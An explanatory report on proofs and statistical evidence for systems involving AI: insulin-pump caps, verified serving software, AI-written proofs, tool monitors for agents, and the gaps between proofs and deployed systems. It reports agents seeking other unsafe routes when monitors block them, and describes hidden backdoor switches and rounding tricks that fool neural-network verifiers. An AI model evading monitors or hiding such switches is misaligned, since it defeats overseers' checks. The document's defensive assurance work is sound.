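Suppose an AI model controls an insulin pump and the manufacturer caps the dose at 2 units an hour. Every five minutes the AI model requests r units, where r is zero or more. A small program keeps a record of the previous 11 doses, which add up to s, and applies this rule:

- if s + r ≤ 2, deliver r;
- otherwise, deliver 2 − s.

The proof must show that any 12 doses in a row total at most 2 units. It has the same two paths as the infusion pump proof. The amount 2 − s is never negative, because the previous 11 doses belong to a run of 12 that already met the limit.

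The record has to cover the last 60 minutes rather than the current clock hour. If it reset at ten o'clock, the AI model could request 2 units at 9:55 and 2 more at 10:00. The proof also assumes that the record is kept when the battery is changed, since a pump that restarted with an empty record could deliver a second full dose immediately.

With those points settled, the proof excludes any larger programmed dose, whether the request comes from a training error, a faulty glucose reading or an attacker who controls the AI model. It covers only the programmed dose, so the patient may still receive several doses at once if a blocked tube builds up pressure and then clears.

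The proof does not show that 2 units is safe for this patient now. Suppose the patient has skipped lunch and has a blood glucose of 110 milligrams per decilitre, and each unit lowers it by 30. Two units could bring it down to 50, well below the 70 at which doctors usually diagnose hypoglycaemia. Insulin also keeps working for several hours, so doses that are each within the cap can add up to a dangerous amount.

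The proof also does not show that the patient gets enough insulin. A pump that delivers no insulin satisfies the cap, but a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without it. The cap itself can cause an underdose, since many patients need more than 2 units with a meal. The manufacturer would have to provide a separate route for mealtime doses, with its own limit and proof.

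A minimum-dose rule would have to depend on the patient's condition, because sometimes the right dose is zero. It might, for instance, require at least 0.8 units an hour while glucose stays above 180. The rule would then rely on the glucose sensor, which can read too low when the patient sleeps on it. The cap needs no glucose reading, which makes it easy to trust but also limits what it can achieve. Proving more about the patient's health will require more assumptions about sensors and physiology.

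### Software that carries the AI model

A monitor is useless if the AI model can bypass it. The pump's motor must accept commands only from the capping program, and the AI model must be unable to alter that program or use up its processing time. If both run on one computer, the operating system must keep them apart. Engineers can prove that the operating system does this for every program it might run, so the proof covers an AI model without anyone analysing the model itself.

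Some practical evidence supports this approach. An opinion piece in Defense One (2025) describes a programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which researchers proved properties of a small drone's flight software. Expert teams then tried to hack the drone and failed, which is good evidence that the formal model left out little that they could have exploited. But the article goes too far in claiming that a proof holds even under conditions nobody has imagined.

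Large AI models run on shared servers, where separation is harder. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a new project with Imperial College London and EPFL to build software with machine-checked proofs for serving language models to users. A fault in such software could expose one customer's queries to another customer using the same graphics processor. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funds the project, and argued in its call for proposals that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a checker examines every proof.

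A proof about servers could also make it harder to steal an AI model. Suppose the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and all data leaving the building's network must pass through a verified gateway that allows at most 2 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights out would take 500 days, or 125 if the thief could compress them to a quarter of their size. As with the insulin cap, the proof covers only the amount and not its effect, so the gateway could still let out a stolen password, which takes only a few bytes.

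Security specialists consider such work important, but not the most urgent. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would most improve AI security. Formal verification of security properties, such as preventing unauthorised copying of data out of a system, came ninth in importance, and rules on what AI agents may access came third. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that could profit from both recommendations, although the ranking came from the people consulted.

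Proof is easier if the system does less. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, by the American research institute RAND, describes a design for data centres that run AI models with a minimum of purpose-built features. The design uses formal methods for the components that need the most assurance, keeps the software fixed, and restricts network connections and physical access. RAND therefore recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that they don't suit general use.

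### What proofs used to cost

Until recently, most of these proofs took too much work to be practical. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that as of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code, and that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for every line of code. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (Dafny, 2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified program that translates C into machine code, were eight times as long as the program.

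Kleppmann points out that for most software, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them. This is partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have too little incentive to prevent them. That is a standard argument for regulation, but few legislators would want to require a proof that takes 20 person-years.

Kleppmann predicted that AI would change this, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and an AI model can then try again. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person, using consumer AI subscriptions, built a verified system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Earlier verified systems on that scale took expert teams years. The author is a specialist in formal methods and does not claim that other people could repeat this, so the result is weak evidence about what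 an ordinary medical device company could do.

### The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) provides a much larger body of evidence. Working with Theorem, a formal methods company, Anthropic used its AI model, Claude, to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is a collection of code that other programs use, for instance to read a compressed file.

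The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs in the hope of making it crash. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that feeds the input to some part of the library. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each test into a property, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) summarises roughly as follows:

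*For every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

An assertion is a condition that the programmer writes into the code and expects always to be true. Claude proved the property for 239 entry points.

Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant that checks them with a small kernel. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that they came to about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a figure of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

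EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. At the pace of the seL4 team, 180 million lines of proof would have taken 18,000 person-years. That comparison overstates Claude's speed, partly because its proofs may be wordier. The seL4 team also proved that their code does what its specification requires, whereas most of these proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. A library that never crashes could still always return the wrong answer. But even if the comparison is off by a factor of a hundred, proofs now take far less work.

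Trying to prove each property also exposed faults. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the widely used XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. In at least one case, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression algorithm follows its published specification.

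Several limits affect what a regulator could conclude from these proofs:

- **Entry points.** Each proof covers the code that one test program can reach. The library may have bugs elsewhere, or bugs that appear only when a product calls its functions in a different order.
- **Patched code.** Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies to the repaired version, and a product that still contains the old one gets no benefit from it.
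- **The formal model.** It describes a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers and laptops use other types of processor.
- **Failures.** There were also targets that Claude could not prove. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those, so the 239 successes are not the result of trying every program and succeeding each time.

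Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result, but it is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes and has invited others to check them. People still need to examine the properties being proved and the formal model of the processor and Linux.

Claude analysed the compiled code, the machine instructions that run, so the proofs don't depend on the compiler. The processor is a more serious limitation. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, published a proof covering a whole Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip believes it is the first of its kind. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, and Leip's proof covers only one program, compared with 123 libraries.

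The same methods can improve the software that runs AI agents. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had an AI model restate in formal languages the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them doesn't show the remaining code is correct.

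As proofs become easier to produce, getting the specification right also matters more. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examined 161 specifications that researchers use to test AI-written verified code and found 80 of them arguably wrong, although the people who compiled the set had accepted them all.

### Monitors for AI agents

An AI agent acts through tools, for instance to open files, make payments or send email, so a monitor can check each request before the tool carries it out. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found this to be the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents.

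A monitor can easily enforce a rule about a single action, such as "no payment above 500 euros". If it keeps a record, it can also enforce rules about order, such as "no access to customer data before the user has logged in". It cannot make the agent finish a task, because it can only refuse or replace actions. It also cannot enforce a rule that depends on information missing from its data, such as whether the recipient of an email will forward the message.

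Rules about single actions leave gaps. An agent that may not pay 1,600 euros at once can make four payments of 400. The developer can close that gap by keeping a running total, like the pump's record of doses, but the agent might then buy gift cards through a different tool. Each new rule covers one more route, and only if somebody has thought of that route.

Checking the whole plan in advance would be better but much harder, because an agent usually chooses its next step after seeing the result of the last one, so the complete plan doesn't exist when it starts. If it can choose among 20 actions at each step, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten steps, before counting different amounts, addresses and file names. A proof about all of them would also need a formal model of everything the tools might return. Dantas and colleagues therefore found that the guarantees from monitoring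 cover only single steps or short sequences.

In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65 percent. A monitor that enforces a verified rule and can't be bypassed should block every action that breaks the rule. When unsafe actions still get through, usually the rules didn't cover them or the monitor misjudged them.

Blocking an AI agent's unsafe actions doesn't ensure that it finishes the task safely. Dantas and colleagues define the "safe success rate" as the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule at any step. They report a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which monitors blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. The safe success rate was still below 5 percent in most settings, because the agents looked for other unsafe routes when the monitor blocked the first one. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier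 tax".

This finding comes from a single unreplicated study, and better agents may well respond to a refusal more sensibly. But it shows why a developer's figure for blocked actions is not enough. An assessor should also ask for the safe success rate and find out what happened in the tasks that failed. A customer can book a hotel room by phone if the agent fails to do it, but a patient is left worse off than before if the agent cancels an old prescription and the monitor then blocks the new one.

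In that last case, as with insulin, doing nothing is not always safe. For agents, a fallback could undo the earlier steps or pass the task to a person. Software can often restore a cancelled booking, but it cannot unsend an email that someone has already read. For irreversible actions, either the monitor has to check before the agent starts that the remaining steps are permitted, or a person has to approve the action first.

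## Checking that the proof holds for the deployed system

Every proof described so far is about a formal model, but patients and customers deal with the deployed system. Before an authority relies on a proof, somebody has to check that the model matches the deployed system.

Some of the best evidence about where they differ comes from conventional software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each came with machine-checked proofs. By reading the code and simulating network and disk faults, the team found 16 bugs:

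- 11 in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the proved code to the network and the disk;
- 3 in the verification tools;
- 2 in the specifications.

They found no bugs in the proved protocols, the rules that keep the servers in agreement, although they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs.

An assessor can check for mismatches in the order below, which starts with the developer's files and ends at the place of use.

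| What to check | How a failure shows | Evidence that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Verification tools | They accept a false claim | The assessor reruns the proof and plants a false claim |
| Specification | A harmful system passes | Broken systems that the specification rejects |
| Formal model | The model and the code give different results for the same input | Mechanical translation, or side-by-side tests |
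| Arithmetic | One network gives different answers on different machines | A proof that allows for rounding on the machine in service |
| Weights | The served weights differ from the proved ones | A proof about the served weights |
| Compiler and hardware | Correct source code misbehaves when it runs | A proof about the machine code, and tests on the real processor |
| Neighbouring components | Malformed files or lost messages cause crashes or wrong results | Tests wherever proved code meets unproved code |
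| Inputs | The system answers inputs that the proof doesn't cover | A runtime monitor that checks each input, with a log |
| Users and surroundings | Harm occurs although every proved property holds | Regular measurement of each assumption |

### The tools and the specification

IronFleet's build tool ran a verifier on each file and read its messages. If the prover inside the verifier crashed, the build tool stopped reading before the crash message and treated the file as verified, so even a program with a false assertion passed. Such a crash was likely because the developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, and it couldn't start.

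The part of the verifier that does the reasoning was not at fault. An assessor can catch this kind of error in minutes by adding a false claim, such as 1 = 2, and checking that the tools reject it. It's best to do this on the computer that will check the real proof, since a shortage of memory there could also crash the prover.

One of the two specification bugs concerned repeated requests. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server that acts on both copies could, for example, charge a customer twice for one payment. IronFleet's servers ignored the second copy, but their specification didn't require them to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification.

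IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included this guarantee, and they added a comment to the code saying so. That is reasonable for a research project, but a bank would need to know about the omission before building on the software. Tests with deliberately broken systems, described earlier, are a good way to find such omissions.

### The formal model and the code

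An assessor should ask how the developer produced the formal model from the code. If an AI system wrote the formal model, it may describe a different program. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a data store that uses a published protocol called Raft to keep its servers in agreement. Claude essentially returned the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In the researchers' benchmark, formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the real code.

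Human programmers have a similar problem in the other direction, when they write code from a specification. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, Antithesis attributes bugs in such programs to the programmers' assumptions. The company sells software testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest the same.

The strongest evidence that the model matches the code is a mechanical translation from one to the other, using rules that somebody has verified. If a rule is wrong, engineers can correct it once and the fix applies to every program. An easier check is to run the model and the code on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This is only testing, so it could miss a rare fault such as the infusion pump's overflow.

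### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a neural network as a calculation with exact numbers. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again. The order of a sum then affects the result:

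- (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0
- (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

Suppose the last unit of a fire-detection network adds 10^8, a smoke reading of 1 and −10^8, and sounds the alarm if the total exceeds 0.5. In exact arithmetic the total is 1, so a verifier can prove that the alarm sounds. But two machines running the same network file can produce different results because of rounding. The alarm sounds on a machine that adds the two large numbers first, but stays silent on one that adds from left to right, because that machine rounds 10^8 + 1 to 10^8.

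Developers often don't choose the order of a network's calculations. *TAO* (2025) attributes varying outputs to how software groups sums, merges operations and schedules work. The network file doesn't specify the order either. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, doesn't contain enough detail about the implementation.

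Few ordinary networks contain weights like 10^8, but smaller errors can still matter when a decision is close. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. For each, they took 32 test images that had been verified as robust using MIPVerify, a verifier built on a mixed-integer solver. They dimmed each image until it only just passed verification, then searched for a small alteration that changed the label. They repeated the search on five implementations of each network, some on ordinary processors and some on a graphics card.

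Jia and Rinard found such an alteration in 82 of 320 cases. One implementation, which uses a faster but less accurate calculation, accounted for 32 of them. They had constructed the images to be borderline, so the figures don't mean that a quarter of all robustness proofs are wrong. CROWN, whose looser bounds leave some margin, accepted 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed versions.

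Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives a better idea of the risk for an honest developer. The study tested a verifier that is itself formally verified and calculates with exact fractions. It computes a number L, which limits how fast the winning class's lead over a rival can change as the input changes. If m is the current lead and ε the largest permitted alteration, the input is robust when

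*m > L × ε*

For three ordinary 32-bit networks, Murray found false results only when ε was about two millionths or less. At the values of ε researchers normally use for these networks, such as 0.3 for the digits, a search found no certified test image whose classification a permitted alteration could change. In 16-bit arithmetic, false results appeared with ε as large as 0.009.

### Networks built to deceive a verifier

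Rounding is much more dangerous if the developer wants to deceive the assessor. Murray added a million to the total of every unit in the digit network's last hidden layer, then subtracted the effect in the output layer. These changes almost entirely cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found a permitted alteration that changed the label. Similar changes to two other networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5 and 7.9 percent of those issued. The true counts may be higher, because the search can miss alterations.

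In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues hid a switch in a digit classifier. When the top-left pixel is slightly brighter than black, the network raises its answer by one, so a 3 becomes a 4. The switch depends on a unit that adds 10^17, −10^17 and 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solver inside the verifier, MIPVerify, lost the 1 through rounding and treated the unit as always 0, so it missed the switch.

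MIPVerify reported that small alterations could cause errors on 4.38 percent of the test images, the same as for the network without the switch. The correct figure was 100 percent, because anyone could brighten that pixel by a permitted amount. In a simpler version of the attack, the team spread the huge weight over as many as 50 layers, which makes it harder to spot.

As a simple defence, they propose changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This didn't affect the classifier's accuracy, but it disrupted the exact cancellation the switch depends on. About half the time, the switch then stays off permanently. Otherwise the verifier can detect it, and in their test it did so for 98.3 percent of the images. The authority is protected in both cases if it approves the altered network instead of the original. But they warn that this defence stops only their own attack, and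 that certification could give developers a reason to look for others.

Even a verifier that accounts for its own rounding can be wrong if it assumes a particular order of addition. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2^53 twice leaves it at 2^53, while adding the two ones first gives 2^53 + 2. Slides from the German manufacturer Continental (2026) show that a verifier using the second order can compute a range containing only 2^53 + 2, which excludes the 2^53 produced by a machine using the first. Researchers have used this weakness to build networks that pass verification but misbehave only in a chosen environment. The slides describe two new tools that allow for different orders, but this work was still unpublished in February 2026.

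An assessor could accept several kinds of evidence about rounding:

- **A stricter check.** Murray's method in essence requires m > L × ε + D, where D limits how far rounding can change the result. Suppose m is 0.5 and L × ε is 0.3. The input passes if D is 0.00001 and fails if D is 1. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the program that applies it is a separate, unverified one in Python, so the assessor would also have to compare the two.
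- **A fixed implementation.** Jia and Rinard want verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. The developer could then use a library that always calculates in the same order, though *TAO* notes that this costs speed and engineering work.
- **A proof about the code.** Some researchers verify the network as a program in C, which specifies many details that the network file omits.

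Jia and Rinard point out that a slightly larger ε guarantees nothing as a safety margin. The rounding error has no fixed relation to ε, and a dishonest developer can make it as large as necessary.

### Quantised weights

Developers often quantise a network after training, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs faster and uses less memory. If the developer verified the network before quantising it, the proof applies to different weights from those in the deployed system.

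Suppose a lending tool computes 0.30a − 0.26b from two positive scores, a and b, and approves the loan if the result is above zero. The developer proves that the tool approves every applicant for whom a is at least as large as b, because the result is then at least 0.04b. Rounding the weights to one decimal place changes the formula to 0.3a − 0.3b, so when the scores are equal, the result is 0 and the tool refuses the loan.

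The assessor can start by comparing the digital fingerprints of the served file and the file used in the proof. Even if they match, the software may convert the weights as it loads them, so the assessor also needs the software's settings and should run a set of reference inputs on the live service. *TAO* proposes a protocol for checking that a remote service's results stay within a set tolerance of the declared network's results. The protocol could expose a swapped model, but a difference within the tolerance can still change a close decision.

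It's better to quantise the network first and then verify the version that customers will use. Quantisation can even help, because whole-number sums don't round and so come out the same in any order, as long as nothing overflows. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach for that reason, although they found in 2020 that researchers had studied verifying quantised networks much less than verifying floating-point ones.

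### Compilers and hardware

A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a processor runs, and it can introduce errors into a correct program. Fonseca and colleagues describe an earlier study that tested 11 C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a verified compiler.

The errors found in CompCert were mostly in code its proof did not cover or in assumptions the proof relied on. Six bugs that silently produced wrong code were in the front end, which reads the source program and had no proof at the time. Two others occurred because the formal model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number, but the assembler, a separate tool, rejected the faulty instructions before they could run. About six years of processor time spent on testing found no wrong code from the proved optimisation stages, where every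 other compiler tested had bugs. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end.

Random tests also helped validate CompCert's mathematical description of the C language, according to a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* by someone who evidently works on CompCert.

A developer can avoid relying on the compiler by proving properties of the compiled program, as Anthropic and Theorem did. The assessor should check that the proof covers the processor family used in the product. Tests on the real hardware are also necessary, because the proof assumes that the chip carries out instructions correctly.

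### Neighbouring components

The shim layers that contained most of Fonseca and colleagues' bugs were small. The code at the boundary between proved and unproved parts typically came to only a few hundred lines. Nine of the 11 bugs there caused a server to crash or hang, and some of the others were worse:

- Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.
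- Chapar applied an update again if the network delivered it twice, which could restore an old value over a newer one.
- Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't check for them inside a client's text, so a client could smuggle in extra commands.

The team built a set of tests that duplicate messages, cut disk writes short and return false errors from the operating system. These tests and others for the specifications and verification tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An assessor could require similar tests for the insulin pump. If the capping program sends the number 20, meaning tenths of a unit, but the motor software reads it as whole units, the pump would deliver ten times the proved maximum.

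AI-written proofs have the same weak points. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had Claude attack a copy without the proofs or documentation, to hide that the code was verified. Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs in about 19 hours.

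Claude found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found two bugs in the code around it. One was in the part that reads the headers of ZIP archives, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes could crash the program when it tried to reserve that much memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. When a program requested nearly 2^64 bytes, the calculation of the necessary space wrapped round to a small number, and the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes. Data could then overflow into neighbouring memory. This is the same kind of arithmetic fault as the infusion pump's, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to at least 11 April 2026.

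### Inputs outside the proved domain

A system usually gives an answer even when the proof does not cover the input, and the answer does not show whether the input was covered. One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing data and then decompressing the result returns the original data. The theorem applies only to data smaller than one gigabyte and to files that lean-zip compressed itself, so it may not cover a damaged or malicious file from elsewhere.

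If a system has few inputs, a runtime monitor can easily detect when one falls outside the range covered by the proof. ACAS Xu takes five numbers, so the monitor can check each against its range and switch to a fallback if any lies outside it. During a trial, the monitor can also record how often this happens. If 300 of 10,000 decisions involve an out-of-range input, the proof does not cover those 300.

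The same check would reject nearly every new image, because almost none is a slightly altered copy of a test image. The monitor can compare general features, such as brightness or the make of an X-ray scanner, but a match doesn't mean the proof covers the image. The developer of a medical network also needs evidence from patients like those the system will serve.

### Changed users and surroundings

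A proof can remain correct but stop protecting people because somebody uses the product differently. Suppose a hospital connects two of the infusion pumps to one patient, both delivering the same drug. Each pump records only its own doses and limits its total to 50 units, so the patient can receive 100 units without either pump's log showing a violation.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) discusses an AI-assisted update to an insulin delivery system, where clinicians, patients, engineers and regulators each understand only part of the product. It recommends recording the assumptions behind each claim and withdrawing the claim if any of them fails. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how well this works, but the idea is practical. For the warehouse cart, the operator could assign someone to measure its stopping distance every month and whenever the floor is resurfaced.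 For the pump, a nurse could confirm that no other device is giving the same drug. An assessor should reject any assumption that nobody is assigned to check.

### Whether the failures count against proof

In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, posted to a mailing list on system safety, Faria (2017) complained that a quotation from Fonseca and colleagues' paper was misleading because it left out the finding that none of the bugs were in the proved protocols. The other evidence about conventional software mostly supports Faria's point. Testers found no wrong code from CompCert's proved stages and no memory errors in lean-zip's proved code. By contrast, Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of reports about four unverified systems.

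Jones (2017) replied in the same thread that a fair comparison would give proof and other techniques the same resources. Fonseca and colleagues don't make that comparison, and they decline to compare total bug counts because the unverified systems were larger and had far more users. Their study is good evidence that proof works where engineers apply it, but it doesn't show that a company should spend a fixed budget on proof.

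The defence also fits some failures less well. One Verdi bug occurred in a function that a tool had generated from proved code. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed. The CompCert developer also mentions cases in which the compiler's back end stopped with an internal error. Neither failure produced a wrong answer, but a proof that every answer is correct doesn't guarantee that the system will give an answer. If a product must keep running, its specification has to include that requirement, along with limits on memory and time.

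The defence is weakest for neural networks, because the failures affected the property that the verifier had certified. Murray's false certificates came from valid reasoning about exact numbers, so one can fairly say that the rounding lay outside the proof. The defence doesn't cover Zombori and colleagues' hidden switch, because there was no valid proof. MIPVerify's answer was wrong even for exact numbers, since 10^17 − 10^17 + 1 is 1. A proof checker that calculated exactly should have rejected the result.

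When a proof is valid, an authority can reasonably spend less of its own effort on testing the proved code and more on the code and equipment around it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have verified. A certificate should also name the exact weights, arithmetic and processor that the proof covers, and give test results for everything else the product needs to work safely.

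## Adding statistical evidence where proof stops

Even a valid proof leaves much of a product's behaviour unverified. No verifier can handle a large language model, and a proof of local robustness covers only a list of images, not the ones customers will send. In such cases an assessor can run the system on a sample of inputs and calculate a statistical bound, an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence. The developer doesn't have to hand over the weights, and the size of the network hardly matters.

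### An acceptable failure rate and a test

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) bases an approval procedure for high-risk AI systems on such bounds. Levy and Perl criticize the AI Act and similar frameworks for demanding acceptable risk without giving a number or a way to measure it. Article 9 does require probabilistic thresholds but doesn't set any.

In the first stage of the proposal, a public authority sets δ, the highest acceptable failure rate, and ε, the range of variation the system must cope with, such as sensor noise or different phrasing. The proposal compares δ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some accidents will still happen below it. In the second stage, the developer samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. The system passes if that limit is no higher than δ, and anyone can repeat the test against the same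 two numbers.

Fixing δ first is the best part of the proposal, because it stops developers from choosing a threshold after seeing their results. But Levy and Perl also allow a narrower ε when the statistical results fall short. They would flag the variations this excludes, which helps, but those may be the ones that cause failures.

### RoMA and gRoMA

The second stage relies on a method by Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*. For a single image, it works as follows:

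1. Make many randomly altered copies of the image, all within ε.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence score that it gives to any wrong label.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula, the Box-Cox transformation, and test again. If that fails too, report no result.
4. Calculate from the curve how often the score would exceed a threshold, such as 60 percent.

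In RoMA's worked example, 10,000 altered copies gave scores with an average of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and RoMA estimates a 95.91 percent chance that a score stays below it.

A wrong answer given with 55 percent confidence would not count as a failure here, because Levy and Katz expect the system to warn its operator when confidence is low. A product without such a warning needs a lower threshold. (Levy and Perl use δ for this threshold as well as for the acceptable failure rate, so anyone borrowing their text should change one of the letters.)

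Only 1,282 of 10,000 test images had scores that followed a normal curve without rescaling. With rescaling, RoMA returned a result for 82 percent of cases in one experiment and 90 percent in another. An assessor should report the remaining images as undecided, as they would when a verifier runs out of time.

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the method from one image to a whole category. The tool runs RoMA on a sample of images, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average when every value lies in a known range. With 100 images for each CIFAR-10 category, the scores ran from 99.52 to 99.91 percent. The margin was 5 percentage points, so even the best score is compatible with a failure rate of about 5 percent.

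Two of their choices make the results look better than they are. The average leaves out images that the network mislabels before alteration, which made up 6.3 percent of its test images. They also took the range for Hoeffding's inequality from the spread of the sample, assuming a normal curve, although a score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They therefore put the chance of exceeding the margin below 0.0005 percent for aeroplanes. But if just over 5 percent of aeroplane pictures failed under every alteration and the rest never failed, a random sample of 100 would miss all the failing pictures about 0.5 percent of the time, a thousand times their figure.

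### Accuracy for common and rare failures

Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1 percent of exact results on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. However, *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), an earlier version of the study they cite, had no exact ACAS Xu results for comparison because the exact method timed out after 24 hours on all five networks. The completed comparison used six small synthetic networks with failure rates between 11 and 95 percent, and RoMA came within 1 percentage point of the exact result on each.

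Sampling also gave a close estimate for a language model with 110 million parameters that labels sentences as positive or negative. The team estimated that the model kept its label after 94.44 percent of single-letter typos. Testing every possible typo gave 94.61 percent, so the estimate was close although the scores had failed the normality test.

This is good accuracy for common failures, but it's almost no evidence about a rate of 10^-9, because 1 percentage point is ten million times as large. For rare failures, the result depends on the far end of the curve. A failure rate of 10^-9 puts the threshold six standard deviations above the average. A sample of 1,000 rarely includes a score more than four standard deviations above the average, so the test for normality can't check the part of the curve that determines the result.

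Suppose one altered copy in a million falls in a small region where the network is wrong with high confidence. A sample of 1,000 will miss that region 99.9 percent of the time, and RoMA could then report an error rate of 10^-9 when the true rate is a thousand times higher. Levy and Perl accept that such a narrow region could lead to a certificate for an unsafe system.

### How many tests a bound needs

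An assessor can count failures directly instead of using the curve. If each test fails independently with probability δ, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − δ)^n. To be 99 percent confident that the failure rate is below δ, the assessor needs about 4.6/δ tests, all passing, which brings that chance down to 1 percent. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more tests, 2.3/m² for a margin of m, because it allows for the wider scatter of results when failures are common.

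| Failure rate or margin | Tests needed if none fails | Time at one hour per test | Tests for a Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 459 | 19 days | 23,026 |
| 10^-3 | 4,603 | 6 months | 2.3 million |
| 10^-4 | 46,050 | 5 years | 230 million |
| 10^-6 | 4.6 million | 525 years | 2.3 × 10^12 |
| 10^-9 | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 2.3 × 10^18 |

Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size for 10^-9 in advance, but they don't give the number. Running that many tests at a million a second would take about 73,000 years.

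A single failure raises the number of tests required for 10^-3 from 4,603 to about 6,600. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that repairing a fault can introduce a new one, so the count has to start again after a repair. Restarting also gives the developer more chances to pass by luck. A system whose failure rate is exactly 10^-3 has a 1 percent chance of passing, but a developer who tries 20 such versions has an 18 percent chance that at least one passes, so the assessor should ask to see the failed attempts.

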